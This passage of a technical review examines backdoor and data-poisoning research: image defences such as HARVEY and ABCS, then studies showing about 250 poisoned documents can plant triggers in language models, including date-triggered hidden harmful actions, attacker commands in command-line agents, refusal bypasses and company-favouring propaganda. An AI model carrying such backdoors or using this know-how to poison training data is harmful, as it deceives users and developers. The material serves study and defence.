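*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) describes a defence called HARVEY, based on the observation that networks usually learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. HARVEY first trains a network briefly on all the data and treats the half with the lowest loss as suspect. It then trains a second network on the suspect examples and makes it unlearn the others, so the network becomes good at recognising the trigger and poor at the real task. Repeating this narrows the suspect set. HARVEY then recovers some clean images and trains a final network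 on everything it has not rejected.

HARVEY separates the examples using a loss equal to a constant times the residual, 1 − p_c. An example counts as suspect if its residual is below 0.5 for the network trained to recognise the trigger. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, HARVEY reduced the success rates of six attacks from at least 98% to below 2%, and a ResNet18 lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on average.

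In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) present their newer defence, ABCS, which starts by identifying the examples to keep. It measures the network's uncertainty about each example by its entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class gets all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. ABCS adds up each example's entropy over 40 epochs, with an unlearning step in each epoch that widens the gap between clean and poisoned examples. It then trains a new network on the examples with the highest totals. On CIFAR-10, ABCS kept about 55% of the data, and none of eight attacks succeeded more than 5.7% of the time on average. One of those attacks succeeded 75.4% of the time against HARVEY.

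These results are compatible with those of Nguyen and colleagues because an image can be hard before the attacker adds the trigger and easy once the network has learned the trigger. In the linear example, the faint image with a correct label begins with a residual of 0.45. If the trigger weight reaches 5, the image's score is 5.2 and its residual is 0.005, while an equally faint image without the trigger still has a residual of 0.45. The hard image helps the network learn the trigger and then looks easier than similar clean images. Mulchandani and Kim saw the same change when a strong line moved hard images into the easier half of their ranking.

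Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY only on carriers chosen without regard to difficulty. In their one test of an attacker who adapts to the defence, the attacker adds many copies of a single clean image as decoys, which doesn't make the poisoned images harder. One of the six attacks, however, keeps the correct labels and slightly distorts the carriers to make their core features less useful. HARVEY reduced that attack's success rate to below 1%, but the attack poisoned half of the target class, and the original images were not selected for being hard.

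Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABCS more directly by adding triggers to the 5% of images that had the highest cumulative entropy before poisoning and changing their labels. The success rates of seven attacks ranged from 79% to 100% without a defence and from 1.3% to 11.7% with ABCS. When the same attacks used random images, ABCS reduced the range to 0.8% to 5.7%. Hard images therefore made ABCS somewhat less effective, but it still removed most of the backdoor. Zhao and Wressnegger also searched repeatedly for images that the model would stay uncertain about after the trigger was added, but it was still much less uncertain about these than about the informative clean images.

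Without a defence, some of the attacks were weaker on these hard carriers. The lowest success rate was 79%, for a trigger that warps the image, whereas every attack on random carriers had reached at least 95%. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the drop to the backdoor being harder to learn from hard images. The altered labels suggest a more specific explanation. A faint frog labelled "airplane" contradicts its label less than a clear frog does, so the network can fit it with a smaller trigger weight, which may be too small to overcome the core feature of a clear test image. In the table of four carriers, the faint image with an altered label needs a weight of 2.2, compared with 5 for the clear one. If this explanation is right, hard images should make better carriers when labels are correct and worse ones when labels are altered. Running both kinds of attack on the same images with the same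 trigger would test this.

An attacker could also try to keep the poisoned examples hard by making the trigger less predictive. When Zhao and Wressnegger gave half of the poisoned examples random labels, the ABCS defence became less effective, and attacks succeeded against it between 9% and 30% of the time. But without any defence, the attacks' success rate fell to between 33% and 79%. A network is less likely to rely on a trigger at test time if the trigger did not help it fit the training labels.

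Neither defence has been tested on the combination that Nguyen and colleagues found effective, a few hard images with correct labels. Zhao and Wressnegger left the correct-label attack out of their test of hard carriers. Nguyen and colleagues tried their attack against older defences, but none of these works by detecting easily learned examples. One removes inactive neurons after training, and throughout the pruning the attack succeeded more often with hard carriers than with random ones. The number of carriers may also matter, because networks learn a trigger more slowly when fewer images contain it. ABCS let through slightly more poison when 1% of the dataset was poisoned than at higher rates, though attack success stayed below 5%. An attack using 250 images would poison only 0.5% of CIFAR-10.

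A defender receives the images after the attacker has altered them, so a difficulty score from ordinary training on that dataset mostly reflects the trigger. Scores from a network trained on other, trusted data would be less affected, because that network has never learned the trigger. An image would be worth inspecting if those scores mark it as unusual for its class but a network trained on the altered dataset fits it very quickly.

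## 250 poisoned documents in language model training data

Studies of data poisoning often give the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. This can mislead for language models, because larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage means more poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

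A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the same cross-entropy used in image classification, with each token in the vocabulary as a class. The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, uses text mostly from the public web, where an attacker can post documents without access to the developer's systems.

### Gibberish after a trigger phrase

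Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio commonly used to make efficient use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

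They measured success by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to degrade the text noticeably. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

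The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference.

These results place the threshold between 100 and 250 documents at each model size, so it could be up to 2.5 times as high for the largest model as for the smallest. If the number of documents needed grows as a power of the amount of training text, the exponent is at most about 0.3. It would be 1 if poisoning required a fixed percentage of the text. "Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment does not rule out slow growth.

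Model size and the amount of text also increased together. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution by clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text help separate the two, because they vary the text fourfold at a fixed model size. In those runs, 250 documents still had a similar effect.

### When the backdoor appears and how long it lasts

The backdoor appeared at a similar point in training in models of every size. The poisoned documents were spread evenly, so every model had seen about half of them halfway through training, but the largest had read far more clean text by then. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for all sizes overlapped throughout training. This is better evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters than the final results alone, because it covers many points in training.

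Souly and colleagues studied timing further with a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed pretraining from copies saved at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps, using only poisoned batches. All three copies learned the backdoor within about four batches, so the amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made little difference.

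Those four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. In other runs, packing more poisoned examples into each batch also raised the number needed for the attack to work. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates. A hundred poisoned examples in one batch contribute to a single update, so the model doesn't change between them. When 250 documents are scattered through billions of tokens, almost every one probably gets its own update. The number of poisoned documents is therefore a good guide to whether an attack will work when they are thinly spread, but less so when they are concentrated.

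Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly. In one run, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. The rate of decline depended on how the poison had been distributed, even among models whose success rates had started near 100%. Souly and colleagues did not run this test on the gibberish backdoor.

Training that targeted the unwanted output weakened the backdoor faster. In a GPT-3.5-turbo model with a planted German backdoor, training on 100 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The same kind of training brought the rate close to zero in the 6.9-billion-weight model.

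In the image experiments with rare patterns, further training without the carriers had almost no effect, probably because the networks already fitted the remaining images. A language model never predicts web text perfectly, so training on clean documents keeps changing its weights, including some that the backdoor depends on.

### Fine-tuning and later replications

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Varying the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted the results with the formula

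success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

where n is the size of the dataset and m the number of poisoned examples. To keep the same success rate when n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, m has to rise by only about three. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so the tiny increase is more reliable than its exact form.

Later fine-tuning studies broadly agree that the number of poisoned examples matters but find very different thresholds. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion weights. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues taught a 4-billion-weight model to add a hidden harmful action to its normal work once the date reached a chosen year. In 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. It became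 common at about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this experiment tests dilution over a narrower range than the Llama experiment's hundredfold range.

Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Training only one model at each number of poisoned documents could therefore put the threshold in the wrong place.

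The evidence on larger models is mixed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested models with up to 70 billion weights and found no consistent trend. One type of backdoor worked well at 1, 4, 7, 12 and 70 billion weights but largely failed at 8 billion, while another worked at 8 billion and failed at 7 and 70 billion. Those models came from different families, so they differed in more than size. No one appears to have repeated the 250-document experiment by pretraining a model larger than 13 billion weights.

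### More complex behaviour and changed preferences

Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

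An experiment with a more harmful behaviour supports this caution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer's command line. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts included the attacker's command. With about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the text) and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

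In a single run with 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, success with the rare string fell to 1.4%. The comparison is rough, because this backdoor also had to survive several stages of clean training, but it shows that 250 is not a general threshold. The number needed depends on the behaviour, the trigger and what happens after pretraining.

A count can also predict the effect of poison that has no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added text favouring one company over a competitor, then measured how often the model preferred that company. They report the poison as a share of tokens, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the shares can be converted into counts.

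| Model size | Share of tokens poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 |

Models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens changed by similar amounts, even though the poisoned share of their training data differed tenfold. The changes were less similar at other model sizes. About 0.6 million poisoned tokens raised the preference by 16.0 points in a model with 150 million weights, while 0.5 million raised it by 11.2 points in one with 1.3 billion. Clean fine-tuning also removed more of the effect from larger models.

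Graf and colleagues also estimated that about 0.13% of attempts to post a comment on a random web page would survive collection and filtering, so getting 250 documents into the training data would take about 190,000 attempts. Having a model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do, removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims about companies.

### Why clean text does not dilute the trigger

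Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it has almost no examples of the trigger followed by ordinary writing. In the terms used for images, the shortcut has almost no exceptions. A simplified calculation shows how this can make the number of poisoned documents matter more than their share of the training data.

As in the linear classifier for images, suppose one weight w responds only to the trigger, so only poisoned documents change it. If poisoned document i has residual r_i, then after a single pass through the data with learning rate η and batch size B

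w = (η/B) Σ r_i, summed over the poisoned documents

The number of clean documents does not appear. A higher learning rate should lower the number of poisoned documents needed. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

A real model has no weight that only the trigger affects. Clean text can change the weights it shares with the trigger, and a penalty on large weights shrinks them at every step. The calculation explains why clean text might only slightly weaken the trigger's effect, but it can't predict a threshold of 250 documents.

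Clean examples help keep the behaviour tied to its trigger. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models showed the behaviour on at most 2% of ordinary requests when clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Clean data trains the model not to show the behaviour when the trigger is absent, which makes the backdoor harder to notice.

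The fraction of training data that teaches a pattern can matter even when the rest of the data does not contradict it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a critical fraction of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after long training, although web text would not contradict facts about invented people. The poisoned documents probably differ because they contain much less information to learn. Many biographies take up much of a model's limited capacity, which it could otherwise use to predict web text, whereas a rule linking one phrase to gibberish takes up very little.

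The fraction also matters when the harm is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned text raised perplexity on clean text. The relative increase approximately followed a power law, Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned fraction. They proved that the exponent a should usually be 2 if the best weights change smoothly with ε, but the fitted values were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time. In this setting, the poisoned and clean text push the same predictions in different directions. A trigger largely avoids that conflict because the altered behaviour applies only where the trigger appears.

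### Trigger strength and the poisoned fraction

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, propose a theoretical explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned documents. They ask how strong a trigger must be when an attacker poisons a fraction π of one class. Their data form two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to each poisoned example and gives it the other class's label, then uses the same trigger at test time.

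The model is a single quadratic neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The vector u is the feature that the neuron detects, and β sets how strongly the neuron responds to the square of that feature. In the lazy regime, training changes how a network combines its internal features but barely changes the features themselves. A fixed random u in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the trigger, so the neuron acts as a linear classifier. In the feature-learning regime, training changes the features too. Seddik and Seddik represent this by choosing the u that responds most strongly to the trigger. When they trained u by gradient descent instead, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

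With fixed features, the trigger's weight is proportional to πα. A test input contains the trigger at strength α, so its score changes by an amount proportional to πα². With learned features, β is proportional to πα² and the neuron squares the trigger again, which gives a change proportional to πα⁴. When the poisoned fraction is small, a constant success rate therefore requires

fixed features: α ∝ π^(−1/2)

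learned features: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the poisoned fraction falls 22-fold, as it does from the smallest to the largest language model, the trigger must be √22 = 4.7 times as strong with fixed features and 22^(1/4) = 2.2 times as strong with learned ones. The table applies the limiting formulas to a classifier with 93% clean accuracy and a target attack success rate of 90%. Trigger strength is measured relative to the spread of the clean data in the trigger's direction.

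| Poisoned fraction of the class | Strength needed, fixed features | Strength needed, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.045% | 117.6 | 12.9 |

Experiments with simulated data, some of it modelled on image datasets, gave exponents close to −1/2 and −1/4. At every fraction tested, a weaker trigger was also enough for an ordinary network when its features could change.

The theory weakens the dependence on the fraction but does not produce a constant count. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every model size, so a constant count would require an exponent of zero. If α stays fixed, both formulas require a fixed fraction, so 22 times as much data would require 22 times as many poisoned documents. The experiments also covered only fractions from 1% to 36%, and even 1% is more than a hundred times the highest fraction in the language models' training data.

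The fraction matters in this theory because clean examples vary in the trigger's direction, so any response to the trigger adds error on clean data. More clean data gives that error more weight. If the clean data varied less in that direction, the trigger strength required would fall in proportion. With no variation, even a very weak trigger would work at any fraction. A rare phrase is closer to this case than the triggers Seddik and Seddik tested, which lay in the direction where the data varied most.

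Their formula implies that low-variance directions are easier for the attacker to exploit, although they write the opposite. The formula agrees with the result of Flynn and colleagues, who proved for squared-error loss that a trigger is most effective in the direction where the data vary least. A formula for the final solution can't explain why 250 documents work and 100 do not, so a theory of this result would need to combine such a rare trigger with a limited number of training steps.

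### Whether the documents are hard carriers

The poisoned documents resemble hard training examples that carry a spurious feature, although this is an inference, since Souly and colleagues did not measure the difficulty of individual documents. Before the model learns the backdoor, it assigns high probability to ordinary writing after the trigger and very low probability to the random tokens. Nothing in the text before the trigger predicts the gibberish, so only the trigger can reduce the model's error where the gibberish begins. Similarly, in an image with an altered label, the core feature points to a class other than the assigned label.

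The resemblance is weaker later in the document. After a few random tokens, the model can use them to predict that more will follow. The trigger is mainly useful for predicting the change from ordinary text to gibberish, so most of the 400 to 900 random tokens may contribute little to the association.

The residual is also a poor measure of difficulty here. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, even a model that has fully learned the backdoor can give each random token a probability of only about 1 in 200,000. Its residual stays close to 1, but the gradients from different random tokens cancel on average, so they stop strengthening the trigger. By contrast, a hard photograph of a dog is always labeled "dog", so a large residual keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

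The harm also takes a different form. When a line makes an image network label a frog "airplane", the line has to outweigh the frog's visible features, and researchers can count the errors. A text prompt has many acceptable continuations, so the gibberish experiment measures how far the trigger shifts the model's distribution over possible text. Each token the model generates also becomes part of its input, so a trigger that produces only a few random tokens may start a long run of them. Researchers therefore can't convert a perplexity increase of 200 into a spurious misclassification rate.

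To test whether an example's difficulty matters, researchers could keep the trigger and the number of documents fixed and vary how well the preceding text predicts the continuation. Earlier experiments found that models rely more on triggers placed on hard images with correct labels. If the same is true of text, the model should rely more on the trigger when the preceding text does not help predict what follows. The finding that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant does not depend on this effect.

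## Eyeglasses in CelebA: removing the hard examples

If a network relies on a spurious feature because of the hard carriers, removing them before training should weaken the shortcut, and removing easy carriers should make little difference. Mulchandani and Kim tested this on CelebA, using eyeglasses as a naturally occurring spurious feature. They trained networks to classify faces as male or female. In the training set, some of the men wore eyeglasses and none of the women did. A network trained only on faces without eyeglasses classified women with eyeglasses accurately. Adding men with eyeglasses to the training set made it classify many of these women as men.

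### Removing carriers from either end

Mulchandani and Kim trained a ResNet50 for 25 epochs and scored the difficulty of each image after the tenth. They then retrained it without either the hardest or the easiest images of men with eyeglasses. Leaving out the hardest 10% significantly raised accuracy on women with eyeglasses, but leaving out the easiest did not, even when this removed 97% of all the images with eyeglasses. Overall test accuracy did not fall significantly.

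The number of carriers therefore can't explain the shortcut. The network relied on eyeglasses when only the hardest 3% of carriers remained, and much less when 90% remained but the hardest were missing. The residual sum from the linear model behaves similarly. Suppose there are 2,500 carriers, and late in training the hardest 250 have residuals of 0.3 while the rest have residuals of 0.001. The hard carriers contribute 75 to the pull on the spurious weight and the others contribute 2.25, so removing the hardest tenth would eliminate 97% of the pull.

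The timing of the removal probably matters too. In the experiments with stray patterns, Yang and colleagues removed the examples that contained the pattern only after training, and the networks kept responding to it.

The line on CIFAR-10 images was the same on every image, but eyeglasses range from thin rims to dark sunglasses. Sunglasses hide the eyes, which may make a face harder to classify, and they are more conspicuous than thin rims. The hardest images with eyeglasses could therefore have both the strongest spurious feature and the faintest core feature. Mulchandani and Kim assume that the difficulty of an example with a spurious feature mostly reflects its core feature, because the spurious features they study vary very little. This assumption is more plausible for their example, a fixed set of negation words, than for eyeglasses. Digitally adding the same pair of glasses to easy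 and hard photographs would separate the effect of a faint core feature from that of a strong spurious one.

### Conflicting group counts

The paper describes the training set in two ways. According to the main text, 10% of the men wear eyeglasses, and the hardest 10% of the men with eyeglasses make up 1% of the training set. The appendix lists 2,500 men with eyeglasses, 2,500 men without and 5,000 women without, so half of the men wear them. If the classes are equally large, neither description gives the 1% figure. The table assumes 5,000 men and 5,000 women.

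| Basis for the count | Men with eyeglasses | Hardest 10% of them | Share of training set | Left after removing the easiest 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, 10% of men | 500 | 50 | 0.5% | 15 |
| Appendix, 50% of men | 2,500 | 250 | 2.5% | 75 |
| Count that would give 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 30 |

One of their charts compares training sets in which 0%, 10% and 50% of the men wear eyeglasses, so the appendix may describe the 50% version. Mulchandani and Kim confirm in their slides that the percentages removed are of only the images that contain the spurious feature, but they give no counts.

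The direction of the result is the same under any of these counts. The claim that "a handful" of images causes the shortcut is less certain, because the hardest tenth could be 50 images or 250. Still, under every count, the few dozen hard carriers left after removing the easiest 97% were enough to maintain the shortcut. If the appendix is right, that removal also left about 2,600 men and 5,000 women. That imbalance should make a network more likely to predict "female", yet accuracy on women with eyeglasses did not improve.

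### Dog sleds and skis

Hard ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 15 classes that each tend to appear in particular surroundings. Skis and dog sleds both tend to appear with snow, trees, hills and people. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network on 100 randomly chosen photographs of skis and 59 photographs of dog sleds chosen to show as little of these surroundings as possible, and left the other classes unchanged. The network classified some dog sleds as skis but no skis as dog sleds, as one would expect if it associated snow with skis.

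They then removed 4% to 20% of the images, taking the hardest from each class, and the network classified fewer dog sleds as skis. For the ski class, this meant removing only 4 to 20 photographs.

This test is closer to ordinary practice than the eyeglasses test, because Mulchandani and Kim did not use information about which images contained snow. But it is less specific. They removed images from all 15 classes, including up to 12 of the 59 dog sleds, so the improvement can't be traced to removing hard ski photographs with snow.

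### When pruning without knowing the carriers can work

Mulchandani and Kim also pruned the CelebA data without using information about eyeglasses. Before training, they removed an equal share of the hardest images of men and the hardest images of women. This again improved accuracy on women with eyeglasses, without any tuning.

The method can work only if the hardest images include the hard carriers. Whether they do depends on the strength of the spurious signal, which grows with the area the feature covers and the share of images that contain it. The researchers call a signal weak if it is at most slightly stronger than the core feature. A weak signal hardly changes how difficult an image is, so carriers are spread evenly over the difficulty ranking, as the men with eyeglasses were. Pruning the hardest 10% of a class then removes about 10% of its carriers, and these are the hardest ones.

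Training examples that contain a strong spurious signal look easy. In Waterbirds, most birds on matching backgrounds fall in the easier half of the ranking, while many of the hardest images show birds on mismatched backgrounds. Removing the hardest 10% of each class would remove about 368 landbirds and 111 waterbirds. If the mismatched images all ranked hardest, this would remove all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land. The background would then predict the label perfectly in the remaining images, and training would do even less to make the network use the bird.

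Pruning without knowing which examples contain the spurious feature therefore suits the case where the shortcut does less harm. When the line was added to randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, the spurious misclassification rate was 13.76% for the weak signal and 58.0% for the strong one. MultiNLI falls between the two cases. Almost half of its training examples with negation words are in the easiest quarter of the training set, and 15% are in the hardest quarter.

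Methods that look for exceptions among a network's early errors also fail when the signal is weak. Even with half of the men wearing eyeglasses and a strong penalty on large weights, early training accuracy did not distinguish the men with eyeglasses from the other images. This training set also has no exceptions to find, since only a woman with eyeglasses would contradict the rule "eyeglasses mean male", and there are none. Giving existing images more weight can't supply that evidence, so removing images with eyeglasses is one of the few repairs that need no new data.

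It is hard to know which case applies. Checking whether carriers are spread evenly over the ranking requires knowing which images are carriers, and the method is meant for people who don't know that. A dataset can also contain both kinds of signal. If a few of the hardest waterbird photographs had a photographer's watermark, pruning the hardest images might weaken a shortcut based on the watermark while strengthening the one based on the background.

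### Pruning with group labels

When the spurious signal is strong, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels to remove the hardest images only from groups that follow the shortcut, such as waterbirds on water, and leave the exceptions in place. The table gives the worst-group accuracy they report.

| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Group labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.81% | 65.9% | none |
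| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 72.6% | validation |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 77.7% | training and validation |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 90.2% | 71.5% | training and validation |
| Removing hard carriers | 90.93% | 75.88% | training and validation |

The paper describes these results as state of the art, but group DRO did better on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the lead over the next best method, which scored 90.3%, is within the error margins. Comparisons with published baselines are also unreliable, because other papers discussed below give group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 72.5% and 91.4%.

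Removing carriers also changes the balance between groups, which can help whether the removed examples are hard or easy. Removing three quarters of the birds on matching backgrounds from Waterbirds, for example, would raise the exceptions' share from 5% to about 17%. Mulchandani and Kim also equalised the two classes. On MultiNLI, removing easy carriers did not improve worst-group accuracy, so rebalancing alone can't explain the gain from removing hard ones. A similar comparison on Waterbirds would show how much of the gain there depends on which birds they removed.

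The method lowered average accuracy from 98.10% to 92.48% on Waterbirds and from 82.8% to 81.07% on MultiNLI. In its press release, NC State (2025) describes eliminating hard samples as free of "significant adverse effects", which fits the CelebA results better than the Waterbirds results.

### Coresets and the opposite advice

A coreset is a subset of the training data chosen so that a network trained on it performs nearly as well as one trained on all the data. The usual advice is to keep the hard examples and drop the easy ones, because easy examples tend to be redundant. Mulchandani and Kim recommend the opposite. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested how such choices affect shortcuts on ten datasets, using five difficulty scores and several rules for selecting examples.

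They measured the strength of the correlation in each coreset as

bias level = the largest value of P(a | y) / P(a) over all classes y and spurious features a

In Waterbirds with equal-sized classes, 95% of waterbirds and 50% of all birds are on water, so the bias level is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. A value of 1 means no correlation, and 2 is the maximum for two equal classes. In UrbanCars-C, a dataset of cars with misleading objects nearby, a random 10% of the data had a bias level of 1.92. The bias level was 1.54 for the hardest 10% by EL2N and 2.0 for the easiest 10%, meaning that at least one of the objects appeared almost only with one class. Keeping only the easiest images removed the exceptions, as the account of strong signals predicts.

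The next table shows worst-group accuracy when they kept 40% of the data. UrbanCars-B has misleading backgrounds instead of objects.

| Dataset | Random 40% | Easiest 40% | Hardest 40% | Random, balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 0.0% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 30.2% | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| UrbanCars-B | 44.8% | 15.6% | 52.0% | 64.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
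| CelebA hair colour | 58.9% | 79.0% | 38.3% | 71.1% |

On the first three datasets, keeping the easiest images was much worse than choosing at random, which supports Mulchandani and Kim's warning against pruning the hardest images when the spurious signal is strong. The amount of pruning is very different, however, because keeping the easiest 40% removes 60% of the data, including many images of only moderate difficulty. Some of the coresets also lowered average accuracy by more than ten percentage points, so a low figure can reflect a generally poor classifier as well as a shortcut.

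CelebA hair colour is an exception to the pattern. Keeping the easiest images gave better worst-group accuracy than balancing the groups, even though women make up 94% of the people labelled blond and easy images would be expected to produce a strong shortcut. This is possibly because the boundary between blond and other hair is vague, so many of the hardest images may have doubtful labels. If so, whether removing hard images helps depends on what else makes them hard, as well as on the strength of the spurious signal.

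Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating difficulty. They built small coresets with the same number of images from each group, and varied only whether they chose the hardest, the easiest or random images. The hardest images gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than the others did. This is consistent with the claim that hard carriers do more harm, but the coresets of hardest images also contained the hardest exceptions. If those exceptions are blurred, atypical or mislabelled, they may teach the network little about the core feature. Varying the difficulty of the carriers while keeping the exceptions fixed would separate the two effects.

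When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept only a few per cent of the data, coresets of the hardest images produced poor classifiers, even though these coresets had the lowest bias level. Dropping the hardest 3% of images before choosing the coreset helped in several of these cases. They also warn that classifiers trained on small coresets of typical images can have high average accuracy despite poor accuracy on the worst group.

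### Separate scores for core and spurious features

EL2N gives one number to an image that may have an easy background and a hard bird. Fazla and Hashemi try to score the two separately without group labels. They first train a network to rely on the spurious feature by repeatedly giving more weight to the images it already fits well. After each epoch, an image with loss ℓ gets the weight

exp(−ℓ / median loss)

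An image with almost no loss has a weight near 1, an image with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with twice the median loss has a weight of 0.14. Exceptions usually have a high loss early in training, so they have less and less influence on this first network.

They then train a second network, shifting its logits by the logarithm of the first network's probabilities. Like the shift in memorisation-aware training, this accounts for what the background already predicts, so the second network has to learn mainly from the bird. An image's spurious difficulty is its average loss over the first network's training, and its core difficulty is its average loss over the second's.

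Fazla and Hashemi fill the coreset first with images of high spurious difficulty, which are mostly exceptions to the shortcut. In larger coresets, they fill the remaining places with images that follow the shortcut and have low core difficulty, which leaves out the hard ones. In small coresets, they choose images from across the range of core difficulty, because easy images alone would be too uniform.

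The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained on 10% of the data, averaged over three runs. MetaShift is another dataset with misleading backgrounds.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 81.15% | 56.61% | 73.15% | 66.00% |
| Random 10% | 62.15% | 1.82% | 65.97% | 51.07% |
| Easiest 10% by EL2N | 39.88% | 0.00% | 53.47% | 35.60% |
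| Hardest 10% by EL2N | 88.13% | 52.67% | 35.19% | 28.53% |
| Random 10%, balanced groups | 92.67% | 71.68% | 70.14% | 84.00% |
| Separate scores | 91.91% | 83.37% | 79.40% | 84.27% |

The separate scores did better than either end of the EL2N ranking on all four datasets. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, however, a random subset with balanced groups did about as well. Ten per cent of Waterbirds is about 480 images, so if the method finds all 240 exceptions, they fill half the coreset and the background hardly predicts the class. Finding the exceptions may therefore account for most of the gain on these two datasets. Core difficulty may matter more on the other two, where the method beat balanced random selection by 9 and 12 points. The 12-point gap, on coloured digits, is uncertain because the balanced result varied by about 14 points between runs.

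To check that the second score measures the bird, Fazla and Hashemi trained networks on Waterbirds images with the background removed and compared the losses. For the 100 images with the highest core difficulty, the two lists of losses had a cosine similarity of 0.918. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even unrelated lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity. For two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75. A correlation between the rankings would be a better test.

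Fazla and Hashemi published the method at a 2026 conference and cite the line experiment as one reason for it. They did not use the eyeglasses data, where their first network might fail to isolate the spurious feature because men with eyeglasses are no easier to fit than men without them.

### Removing images by their estimated effect

An alternative is to estimate how each training image affects the group on which the network fails. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, approximate a network's confidence on a validation image as a sum of contributions from the training images. If τ(g)_i is the average contribution of training image i to group g and ℓ_g is the network's loss on that group, the image's score is

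A_i = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)_i / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g)

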